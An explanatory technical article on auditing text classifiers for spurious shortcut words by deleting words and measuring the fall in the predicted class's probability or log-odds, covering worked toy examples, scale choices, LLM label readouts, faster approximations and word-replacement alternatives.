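# Detecting shortcut words in text classifiers by deleting words

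## Shortcut words in text classifiers and why test accuracy hides them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to flag abusive comments. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or, for rarer words, fragments of words. It then uses the tokens to compute a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the predicted class. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) similarly defines a classifier as a mapping from an input's features to one number between 0 and 1 for each label.

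The steps are easiest to follow in logistic regression on word counts, one of the simplest classifiers. Every word in the vocabulary has a coefficient, positive if the word points towards one class and negative if towards the other. To classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, the program adds up the coefficients of its words to get a score s, and the probability of "favourable" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose "slow" has a coefficient of −0.8, "Spielberg" has +1.2, and the other words in "a slow film from Spielberg" have coefficients of zero. The score is 0.4 and the probability 0.60, so the predicted class is "favourable". Without "Spielberg", the score would be −0.8 and the probability 0.31.

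The training program sets the coefficients using texts with known labels. It measures the probability the classifier gives to each correct label and adjusts the coefficients to raise it. Modern classifiers replace the list of coefficients with a neural network, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it, but they learn from labelled examples in the same way. Training can make either kind of classifier rely on any word that helps predict the labels in those examples, regardless of why the word helps.

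### Shortcuts and the test set

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a word-count classifier on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large coefficients for favourable reviews included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". For unfavourable reviews, "seagal", from the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, carried more weight than "failure". Steven Spielberg's name accompanies praise because his films have mostly had good reviews, but mentioning him doesn't praise the film. Wang and Culotta had people judge 264 of the heavily weighted words. They classed 90 as spurious, meaning that they correlate with a label without being evidence for it, and the other 174 as genuine, meaning that a competent reader would use them as evidence.

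A classifier that relies on "Spielberg" has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the task itself. Shortcuts can also keep a model from learning better evidence, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes. Once a shortcut lets the model fit most of the training examples confidently, the error on those examples is close to zero, so the model learns little else from them. It can then memorise the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

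Classifiers are usually tested on labelled data set aside before training. This test can miss shortcut words because the test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. For example, ten sentences in a test set of 1,000 might mention Spielberg, nine of them favourably. A classifier that labels all ten favourable gets nine right. A classifier that ignores the name and judges the rest of the sentence with 85% accuracy gets eight or nine right. The shortcut therefore doesn't lower accuracy on this test and may well raise it slightly.

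Wang and Culotta saw the same thing in real data. They split their test sentences into a group where a spurious word pointed to the correct label and a counter-evidence group where it pointed to the wrong one, such as unfavourable sentences containing "spielberg". When they removed spurious words from the classifier's vocabulary, performance on the counter-evidence group rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for Kindle product reviews, but performance on the first group fell by about 20%. The first group was larger, so the overall score fell, and someone choosing between the two classifiers by that score would have picked the one with the shortcuts.

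In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect by planting a shortcut. They deleted the word "honestly" from a set of comments with emotion labels, then added it to none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. They then trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the emotion. Its accuracy was 91.4% on test comments with the same pattern and 20.3% on test comments with the rates reversed. This is a severe test, because reversing the rates makes the word misleading and the planted correlation is stronger than most natural ones.

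Natural data also show a gap, though a smaller one. CivilComments is a large public collection of online comments, each labelled toxic or not and marked with which of eight identities (Muslim, white, female and so on) it mentions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on it and measured an average accuracy of 92.59%. They also measured accuracy for each of the 16 combinations of identity and label, and the lowest, known as worst-group accuracy, was 58.97%. The gap shows that errors are concentrated in one part of the data. It does not show which words are responsible, and some of it could come from comments that are harder to judge.

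### Three claims about a word

People who talk about "spurious correlations" in a classifier may mean any of three things:

- The word correlates with the label in the data.
- The model's prediction depends on the word.
- The prediction ought not to depend on the word.

Counting labelled texts is enough to measure the correlation between a word and a label, and it doesn't require a model. Testing whether a particular model depends on the word requires changing the input and observing the output. Whether the prediction should depend on the word is a judgement about the task that neither counting nor probing can settle.

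A word can correlate with a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a task in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, the standard training set for this task, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word is present. They collected ten patterns with such correlations, had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a later model of similar design with more pretraining, relied on six after training on the same data. One pattern ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no"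 in the second) had an odds ratio of 10.01, which would put it near the top of a list ranked by correlation, but the tests did not confirm that either model relied on it.

To judge which words ought to matter, Wang and Culotta asked two annotators whether, all else being equal, they would expect a word to be a determining factor in the label. The annotators agreed on 96% of words, which suggests that most cases are easy. Defining a spurious correlation in general is harder. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that researchers often use the term without defining it formally, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates words that are irrelevant to the label from words that matter but cannot determine it alone.

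The deletion drop is the fall in the model's score for its predicted class when a word is deleted. It tests only whether the prediction depends on that word. In a positive film review, deleting "Spielberg" may lower the score as much as deleting "wonderful", and only someone who understands film reviews can tell that the classifier should rely on "wonderful" but not on "Spielberg".

### Where word deletion comes from

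The idea is older than the neural networks people now apply it to. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trace it to two methods from 2008, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and one by Lemaire and colleagues, which could explain a prediction from any type of classifier. Both methods vary one feature of the input, average the resulting predictions, and subtract this average from the original prediction to get the feature's contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also noticed that if either of two features is enough for the prediction, masking one at a time changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

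Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the approach to words in neural sentiment classifiers. They erased a word, computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and averaged this over all the test examples containing that word. For their most accurate network, the top-ranked words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". All three express sentiment, so a large effect is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

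They also found negative values, where erasing a word improved the prediction. One came from an unfavourable review, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", in which "revelatory" had pulled the network towards the wrong answer. Finding such cases requires knowing the correct label. The deletion drop uses the model's predicted class instead, so an auditor can compute it on unlabelled text.

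### Which classifiers learn shortcuts

Two kinds of text classifier are common in 2026. One is a small pretrained model such as BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples of the task. The other is a large language model that is given the text and a written instruction (the prompt) and replies with a label. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which now have stronger successors. The large models did slightly better on film reviews, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 against 94.8 for the best small model, but worse on sorting news by topic, with 91.4 against 94.6. Classifying a million film reviews cost between 12 and 33 dollars with the small models and at least 843 dollars with the large ones, so small models will probably remain in use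 for some time.

Access to scores is the more important difference for an audit by deletion. Fine-tuned models expose their scores and probabilities. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial interfaces to large models typically return only a label, or a stand-in for probability that users cannot compare across providers. With labels alone, an auditor can detect a deletion that flips the prediction but not one that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60.

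Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on cues such as dialect markers as a frequent result of standard training. Zhou and colleagues make the broadest comparison of cues and sort shortcuts into three classes. Occurrence shortcuts are a single term, a set of synonyms, or a category of words such as country names. Style shortcuts are a formal or casual register, or a particular author's way of writing. Concept shortcuts arise when a text also discusses another subject, such as a beer's aroma when the task is to rate how it feels in the mouth, or when opinions on the two subjects are correlated. BERT was vulnerable to all three. The results for the planted word "honestly", in restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and in the emotion data, show that model size has little bearing on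 how vulnerable a classifier is. The figures are macro F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, first with the planted pattern intact and then with it reversed.

| Model | Yelp, intact → reversed | Emotions, intact → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 → 0.314 | 0.834 → 0.353 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.514 → 0.472 | 0.761 → 0.442 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.723 → 0.161 | 0.675 → 0.565 |
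| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.555 → 0.456 | 0.714 → 0.485 |

The Llama models' performance mostly dropped less than BERT's. The larger Llama 2 did far worse than the smaller one on Yelp but better on emotions. Neither of the larger model's drops was statistically significant, so a different set of training runs might change how the two rank.

Better pretraining seems to reduce reliance on some shortcuts but not others. Ravuru and Srivastava measured about 52% accuracy for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa on HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.66%, about three points below BERT's. Wide exposure to language may teach a model that word overlap is weak evidence without weakening its association between mentions of certain groups and toxicity.

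Researchers disagree about whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label and picks the label that makes it most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that this protects against shortcuts because the model has to account for the whole text, not just one convenient cue. Their generative classifiers had the best accuracy under changed conditions on all five benchmarks, but four of those were for images. On CivilComments, the only text benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4% while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

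Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, got the opposite result on the same data. Their pretrained generative classifier, built on the language model GPT-2, had a worst-group accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 44.8% for BERT. They also rewrote film-review sentences so that 90% of the favourable ones were in youth slang and 90% of the unfavourable ones in mock Shakespearean. When they assigned the styles at random in the test, worst-group accuracy was near zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT, though overall accuracy was similar. They reverse the argument of Li, Kumar and Pathak, explaining that a model that must account for the whole text must also account for the shortcut.

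BERT and GPT-2 differ in many ways besides this, so Kasa and colleagues also compared two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial numerical data, and the generative one again did worse. The two teams may disagree on CivilComments partly because they chose their final models differently. Li, Kumar and Pathak selected for accuracy balanced across classes and gave up far more ordinary accuracy than Kasa and colleagues, who selected for a score weighted towards the more common class. For text, one favourable benchmark is weak evidence that generative classifiers are safe. Kasa and colleagues did get better worst-group results from some hybrid models, which are trained generatively but predict the label in a single step.

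Prompted models can have shortcuts without task-specific training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which gender has no diagnostic value. They then changed a single gender word and left the clinical evidence unchanged. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and hypertension had the highest rate. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on labelled summaries, so auditors have no task training set in which to measure the correlation. They can find the dependence only by editing the input and running the model again.

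## Measuring how far a prediction falls when a word is deleted

Measuring the deletion drop takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the complete text and record the probability of every class.
2. Note the predicted class, which stays fixed from here on.
3. Delete one word, leave everything else as it was, and run the classifier again.
4. Subtract the new probability of the predicted class from the original one.
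5. Put the word back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next word.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, write the result for word i as

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where x is the text and f is the model's score for the class in question. With probabilities, the drop lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the word supported the prediction and negative if the word counted against it. Some auditors fill the gap with a mask or a substitute word, which the next section covers. Here the word simply disappears.

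### A worked example

In an invented example, a word-count classifier for film reviews has weights of +3.0 for "spielberg", −1.2 for "dull", −0.8 for "slow" and zero for every other word. The sentence "Spielberg directs a dull, slow film" scores 1.0, so the probability of "favourable" is 0.731, even though the only opinions in the sentence are unfavourable.

| Deleted word | Score without it | Probability of "favourable" | Drop |
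|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.612 |
| dull | 2.2 | 0.900 | −0.169 |
| slow | 1.8 | 0.858 | −0.127 |
| directs, a or film | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0 |

Deleting the name reverses the prediction. Deleting "dull" or "slow" makes the classifier more confident, because those words were holding the score down.

The example also shows why both probabilities have to be for the class predicted before the deletion. Without "Spielberg", the most probable class is "unfavourable", at 0.881. An auditor who compared the highest probability before and after the deletion would get 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150, as if the name had weakened the prediction.

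Most deletions in real texts don't change the predicted class. When Pham and colleagues deleted single tokens from the inputs of three BERT classifiers, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, 4.9 points for sentence pairs of about 24 tokens, and 1.1 points for reading-comprehension texts of about 299 tokens. Access to the classifier's scores is therefore important, especially for long texts, because a score can fall even when the predicted class stays the same.

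### Probability and log-odds

If the same classifier also has weights of +2.5 for "excellent" and +1.5 for "moving", the sentence "Spielberg's film is excellent and moving" gets a score of 7.0 and a probability of 0.999, assuming the program strips the possessive ending. Without the name, the score is 4.0 and the probability is 0.982. The probability drops by only 0.017, although the name has the same weight as before.

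This is saturation. The curve that converts scores into probabilities is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1, so a confident prediction barely moves when it loses a piece of support. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), undo the flattening. The log-odds version of the drop is

log-odds(f(x)) − log-odds(f(x without i))

In logistic regression, the log-odds of "favourable" are the score s. Deleting "Spielberg" therefore lowers them by 3.0 in both sentences, from 1.0 to −2.0 and from 7.0 to 4.0. The log-odds drop of a word that occurs once is always its weight when the predicted class is "favourable", and minus its weight when the predicted class is "unfavourable".

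Neural networks lack this regularity, but log-odds still remove the flattening caused by the final conversion to probabilities. Pham and colleagues use log-odds for all their deletion scores.

Other scales use log-probabilities. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which speeds up deletion for large language models, subtracts log-probabilities. Li and colleagues divide the change in log-probability by the original log-probability. The choice of scale matters a great deal, as the figures for deleting "Spielberg" from the two example sentences show.

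| Scale | "dull, slow" sentence | "excellent and moving" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.612 | 0.017 |
| Log-probability | 1.81 | 0.017 |
| Relative change in log-probability | 5.8 | 18.9 |
| Log-odds | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Log-probability magnifies changes in probability near 0 but not near 1, so for confident predictions it saturates almost exactly as probability does. The relative version overcorrects, because the log-probability of a confident prediction is close to zero and dividing by it produces a large number. That may be one reason why Li and colleagues report a score of 104 for "masterpiece" in their most accurate network and only 3.3 in their simplest one.

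Log-odds, however, magnify trivial changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99999 to 0.9999 is a log-odds drop of 2.3, but it would make no difference to anyone using the classifier. The probability drop measures how much the word matters to this prediction, while the log-odds drop gives a better idea of how much it could matter in a text with less other evidence. It makes sense to record both, and to wait for the results before deciding how large a drop should count.

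Rounding can distort the log-odds. A reported probability of 0.999 could be anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, which corresponds to log-odds from 6.5 to 7.6. Taking the class scores from the model before it converts them to probabilities avoids this problem. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. Auditors who compare figures across papers should also check the base of the logarithm. Pham and colleagues use base 2, in which a drop of 3.0 in natural log-odds becomes 4.3.

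### Choosing what to delete

Tokens can be fragments of words, so a neural classifier might split "Seagal" into "sea" and "gal". Deleting only "gal" would leave a different word in the text, and the drops in the prediction from deleting each piece may not add up to the drop from deleting the whole name. The safest way to test a word is to remove it from the raw text and then retokenize what remains.

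Names such as "Steven Spielberg" are better deleted as a unit. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested a more general version. To score a word, they deleted, one at a time, every run of N consecutive words that contained it, and averaged the drops in the prediction. They tested this on documents made of ten sentences from different newsgroup posts, counting a hit when a method's top-ranked word came from a post that belonged to the predicted newsgroup. Deleting runs of seven words gave a higher hit rate than deleting single words for all five networks, and for one of them the rate rose from 54% to 77%.

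When the networks had to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural, longer runs of words were worse for identifying the verb's subject. This makes sense, because averaging over neighbouring words blurs the difference between them. Single words are the natural choice for an audit that has to identify the word responsible.

When a word is repeated, deleting every occurrence tests whether the prediction depends on the word, while deleting one tests whether it depends on that mention. If "Spielberg" occurs twice and the toy classifier counts both mentions, deleting one lowers the log-odds by 3.0 and deleting both lowers them by 6.0. If the classifier only checks whether a word is present, deleting one mention changes nothing. Štrumbelj and Kononenko noticed that different words can substitute for each other in the same way.

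For classifiers that compare two sentences, the effect of deleting a word depends on which sentence it is deleted from. Pham and colleagues give the example of "Two men dressed in black practicing martial arts on a gym floor" and "Two men are doing martial arts", where the first sentence implies the second. Deleting "martial" from the first sentence removes support for the second, while deleting it from the second only makes that sentence vaguer. An auditor should therefore delete from one sentence at a time and keep separate results for each.

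### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes usually computes probabilities by raising e to the power of each class score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Deleting a word can then lower the probability of the predicted class either because the word supported that class or because it counted against a rival class. Poerner and colleagues point out that probabilities mix these two effects, and they measure the fall in the raw class score instead.

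The probability or log-odds of the predicted class is a better main measure for an audit than its raw score, which can mislead. Suppose a news classifier gives a headline scores of 2 for sport, 1 for business and 0 for politics, so that sport has a probability of 0.665. The word "referee" lowers the business score by 2 and has no other effect. When an auditor deletes it, the business score rises to 3 and the probability of sport falls to 0.259. The prediction depended on "referee", but the raw score for sport hasn't changed. Conversely, deleting a word that adds 2 to every class score lowers the raw score for sport by 2 but doesn't affect the prediction. If the auditor also records the scores of the other classes, they can see which one gained.

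A shortcut may point to just one class out of many. Poerner and colleagues used a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics, in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group. When they traced a network's prediction for one of those posts back to its words, the name came out as relevant, though a human annotator had not marked it.

### Language models that answer with a label

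Before a large language model produces each token of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An auditor can use these probabilities as class scores by listing the possible labels in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, then reading only the probabilities of those letters as the first token of the answer. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes this as a first-token readout. It takes one run of the model and no text generation.

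Letters are convenient because each is normally a single token. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) chose them over numbers, which would need one run per digit and another to mark the end. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) found that two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, work well as classifiers of this kind without further training.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) describe the deletion procedure for such models in *Jevidence*. They rescale the probabilities of the permitted letters to sum to 1 and note the most probable letter. They then delete parts of the document one at a time, leaving the question and answer options intact, and measure how far that letter's probability falls. They delete sentences, table rows and headings, but the procedure is the same for words.

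Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. If A has 0.02 and B has 0.01, the rescaled probability of A is 0.67, even though the model gave 97% of the probability to other tokens. Recording the total before rescaling preserves this information. Cheng and colleagues also switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With that mode on, deleting a word could change the reasoning as well as the answer, and random variation in the reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of the word.

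### Computing cost

Testing every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each deletion. For a word-count classifier the extra runs are unnecessary, since the auditor can read the weights directly. For a neural network, ten thousand reviews of 200 words each require about two million runs. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured for classifying film reviews, these would cost roughly 24 to 66 dollars with a small fine-tuned model and at least 1,700 dollars with the large commercial models, assuming their interfaces returned usable scores.

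Liu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large language models in several ways, one of which was to reuse stored values. These models read from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth word doesn't change the internal values for the first 49, and the program can store those values instead of computing them again. In theory this saves about half the computation, though in practice it made the procedure about 1.6 times as fast. It doesn't work for BERT, which reads in both directions.

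Another is to delete paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest drops. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the drop for a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the drops for its sentences. This works less well if a group contains words that push the prediction in opposite directions. Removing the "dull, slow" sentence from the toy classifier lowers the log-odds by just 1.0, the sum of 3.0, −1.2 and −0.8, which hides most of the effect of the name.

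Liu and colleagues also ran the deletions on smaller models from the same family. Drops from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and drops from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Combining the methods gave speed-ups of more than 300 times. These tests used questions about a supplied text, where a good answer depends on the same few passages regardless of the model. Shortcuts are less likely to carry over between models, given how BERT and RoBERTa differed in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests. An auditor can use a smaller model to find words to test, but must still measure the drops on the model under audit.

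### Estimating every drop at once

Other methods avoid the separate runs. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every token. Multiplying a token's gradient by the difference between its original numbers and a replacement, such as zeros, estimates the effect of removing the token. *GAUGE* (2026) uses this kind of approximation in a classifier that combines several types of input.

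The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the original text and the altered one. This is a poor assumption on the probability scale because of saturation. For the "dull, slow" sentence, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.590 for "Spielberg", close to the true 0.612. For "excellent and moving", it predicts 0.003 when the true drop is 0.017. On the log-odds scale, both estimates are exactly 3.0 because the toy classifier is linear there. A network also has nonlinear steps inside it, so changing the scale doesn't fully remove the problem. A similar problem arises in tracing a prediction back to training examples, where *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that gradients of −log p vanish when the model is confident.

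*DePass* (2025) tracks how much each input token contributes to the network's internal values during a single run, and uses this to divide the final output among the tokens. It can score subword pieces or whole words. A token's share of the output is a different quantity from the drop after deleting that token, so these scores are better for ranking words than for replacing the deletion measurement.

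Cheng and colleagues trained a small model to predict the drops from attention, the values that determine how much a language model draws on each token when processing another. For each passage, the predictor takes the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt to that passage and combines the values using fixed weights. To find these weights, they computed exact deletion drops for passages in 44,747 training questions and maximised the correlation between predicted and exact drops within each question. The predictor added 2–7% to the time of an ordinary run and was 33 to 36 times as fast as exact deletion. Because it was trained on correlation, it ranks passages but does not estimate the size of the drop.

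The predictor's top-ranked passage matched the evidence marked by human annotators more often than exact deletion's did on 20 of 24 models. When Cheng and colleagues put a wrong answer into the question, the predictor still found the relevant passage, while exact deletion did much worse. This suited their goal of finding evidence for the correct answer. But an auditor looking for shortcuts needs to find the parts of the text that move the model even when they are not evidence, and a predictor that favours sensible evidence could miss them.

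### A guaranteed estimate

None of these fast methods guarantees how close its estimates are. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) provides an algorithm that does, under an assumption about the model. The algorithm replaces the choice between keeping and deleting token i with a number w_i that runs from 0 (keep) to 1 (delete). Raising w_i reduces the attention that other tokens give to token i. The output is then a smooth function of all these numbers, and setting one to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the output without that token. The other tokens keep their original positions, so the result differs slightly from cutting the word out of the text.

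The algorithm approximates this function by a Taylor series around the full text. The first-order terms are the gradients, which one backward pass computes exactly. The higher-order terms describe how the gradients change. For n tokens, there are n² second-order terms and n³ third-order terms, which is too many to compute. Instead, the algorithm changes all the function's inputs at once in random proportions and measures how the gradients change in that direction. It combines the results from many random directions to estimate the higher-order terms that belong to each token, since the influence of the other tokens cancels out on average. It then runs exact deletions for the tokens whose estimates seem least reliable.

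The assumption is that the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Formally, the overall size of the terms of order r must be at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive B, where α is a function that describes how sensitive the model is. If α(4) is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within ε·α(4) of the exact value. The number of model calls is at most a constant times

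(√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

or n, if that is smaller. The formula doesn't contain the length of the text, so in principle a book needs no more calls than a long article. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, no algorithm using the same kind of calls can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The constant is large, though. With ε = 1/16 and δ = 0.01, the settings used in the proof require about 19,500 calls, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the number of calls for a text with fewer tokens than that. Each call for a random direction also takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the method needs access to the model's internals. The settings in the proof are probably more cautious than necessary. Liaw and colleagues used eight random directions per trial in their experiment.

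That experiment was a proof of concept that used one prompt of 12 short passages and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires. But the experiment first used the gradient to find the passage containing the answer, measured that passage's effect exactly, and tested the algorithm on the other 11. A text with one dominant word would need the same treatment, and nobody has yet shown that the stability assumption holds for classifiers with strong shortcuts.

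For small fine-tuned classifiers and texts of ordinary length, measuring the drop for every word exactly is fast enough that an auditor has little reason to estimate it. For a large model or very long documents, a practical compromise is to use a fast method to choose a few dozen words per text, add a random sample of the remaining words to see what the method misses, and measure all of their drops exactly.

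## Choosing what to put in place of the deleted word

In the measurements so far, nothing replaces the deleted word, which sometimes leaves a broken sentence. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" leaves "It's a", and if the probability of "favourable" falls, the cause could be the missing praise or the missing noun. Researchers have therefore tried various replacements, each of which tests something different about the model.

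| Replacement | What the model receives | What the drop compares the prediction with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A shorter text | The prediction if the author had left the word out |
| An unknown-word or mask token | A text of the same length with a marker in the gap | The prediction if some word stood there but the model couldn't tell which |
| Zeros | A text of the same length with an all-zero list of numbers in the gap | The prediction for an input that no real text produces |
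| Words from a language model | Many complete texts, one for each proposed word | The average prediction if only the context determined the word |

An auditor can replace the deleted word with the unknown-word token, which tokenizers use for anything outside their vocabulary, or with the mask token, which BERT's pretraining used to hide words that the model had to predict. Some auditors use the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length. Others leave the word in place but block the network's attention to it.

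In the toy classifier from the previous section, the first three options give the same drop because none of them adds anything to the score. A neural network's output also depends on word order and grammar, so the choice of replacement can change which words look important.

### The objection to deletion

A sentence with a word missing may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities to such inputs. Deleting a word could therefore lower the predicted probability even if the word has no bearing on the prediction. In their example, a classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" favourable with a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability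 fell to 0.890, although a comma should have little bearing on the rating.

The error may also differ between classes. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as unfavourable. Breaking the grammar of a favourable review would produce a large drop even if the deleted word expressed no opinion, while doing the same to an unfavourable review would produce none. An auditor would then report too many shortcuts towards "favourable" and too few towards "unfavourable".

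Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a given trained model, the change in the text clearly caused the drop, but we cannot assume that the drop reflects something the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then replaces each word with the mask token. The input is now the same every time, and it never appeared in training. The classifier's output for it depends largely on chance factors, such as the network's random starting values, and these factors affect the score of every word.

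### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt proposed the same remedy, which the first team calls input marginalization and the second calls occlusion with language modelling. Instead of leaving a gap, they fill it with words that fit:

1. Put a mask token in place of the word and have BERT compute the probability of every word in its vocabulary at that position.
2. Insert each candidate in turn and run the classifier on the resulting text.
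3. Average the classifier's predictions, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
4. Subtract the average from the original prediction.

As a formula, the score of word i is

a_i = f(x) − Σ_w p(w | x without i) · f(x with w in position i)

where p is the language model's probability for candidate w and the sum runs over all candidates. Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities, as here. Kim and colleagues convert f(x) and the average to log-odds before subtracting. In the "great fun" sentence, putting "not" in place of the comma lowers the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average.

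BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, too many to try as replacements for every word. Kim and colleagues keep only candidates with a probability above 10⁻⁵ and rescale the weights, while Harbecke and Alt draw 100 candidates at random. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the ten most probable candidates, but this still requires running the classifier ten times for each word in the text.

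The remedy reduced the scores of words that shouldn't matter. In film reviews, words that annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.175 on average with the padding token and 0.053 with input marginalization. The remedy also produced quite different scores from deletion. Harbecke and Alt found that the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60 for comparing two sentences, 0.52 for film reviews, and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

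The methods disagree partly because deletion measures how much the prediction depends on a word, while substitution measures how much other words in its place could change the prediction. In the unfavourable review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deleting "forced" made little difference, probably because "condescending" was enough for the prediction. Substitution gave "forced" a high score because BERT's candidates included "beautiful" and "wonderful", which turned the prediction favourable.

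Substitution can also make a word's effect appear to be the opposite of what a reader would expect. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, examined "good film, but very glum", which a classifier gave a 0.98 probability of being favourable. BERT's replacement for the last word was "bad" in 26 of 100 draws, which cut the probability to 0.003. Those draws alone lower the average probability across replacements by about 0.25, so "glum" appears to support the favourable prediction. It does compared with "bad", but an auditor could easily misread the score as evidence that the classifier treats "glum" as praise.

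The method also needs a language model whose text resembles the task's data. On the grammar task, BERT tended to repair faulty sentences, for example by changing "John paid me against the book" to "for the book", but rarely damaged correct ones. Words in faulty sentences therefore had an average score of 0.275, compared with 0.038 in correct sentences. A spam filter might show a similar imbalance, because a language model trained on edited prose would replace spam's odd wording with ordinary words.

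### The reply in "Double Trouble"

Pham and colleagues tested whether replacing a single word works better than deleting it and found no evidence that it does. Kim and colleagues had compared their method with inserting padding or unknown-word tokens, but not with deleting the word and closing the gap. They also used a measure of success that favoured their own method.

The usual measure, the deletion metric, removes the highest-scoring words one at a time until 20% of the text is gone. It then takes the area under the curve of the model's probability as words are removed. If the scores are right, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. Kim and colleagues used a version that replaces each word with BERT's top suggestion instead of deleting it. Pham and colleagues ran both versions on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences and phrases.

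| Metric (lower is better) | Scores from deletion | Scores from substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| Substitutes the top words | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |

Each method wins on the metric that alters the text in the same way, so neither row can settle which is better.

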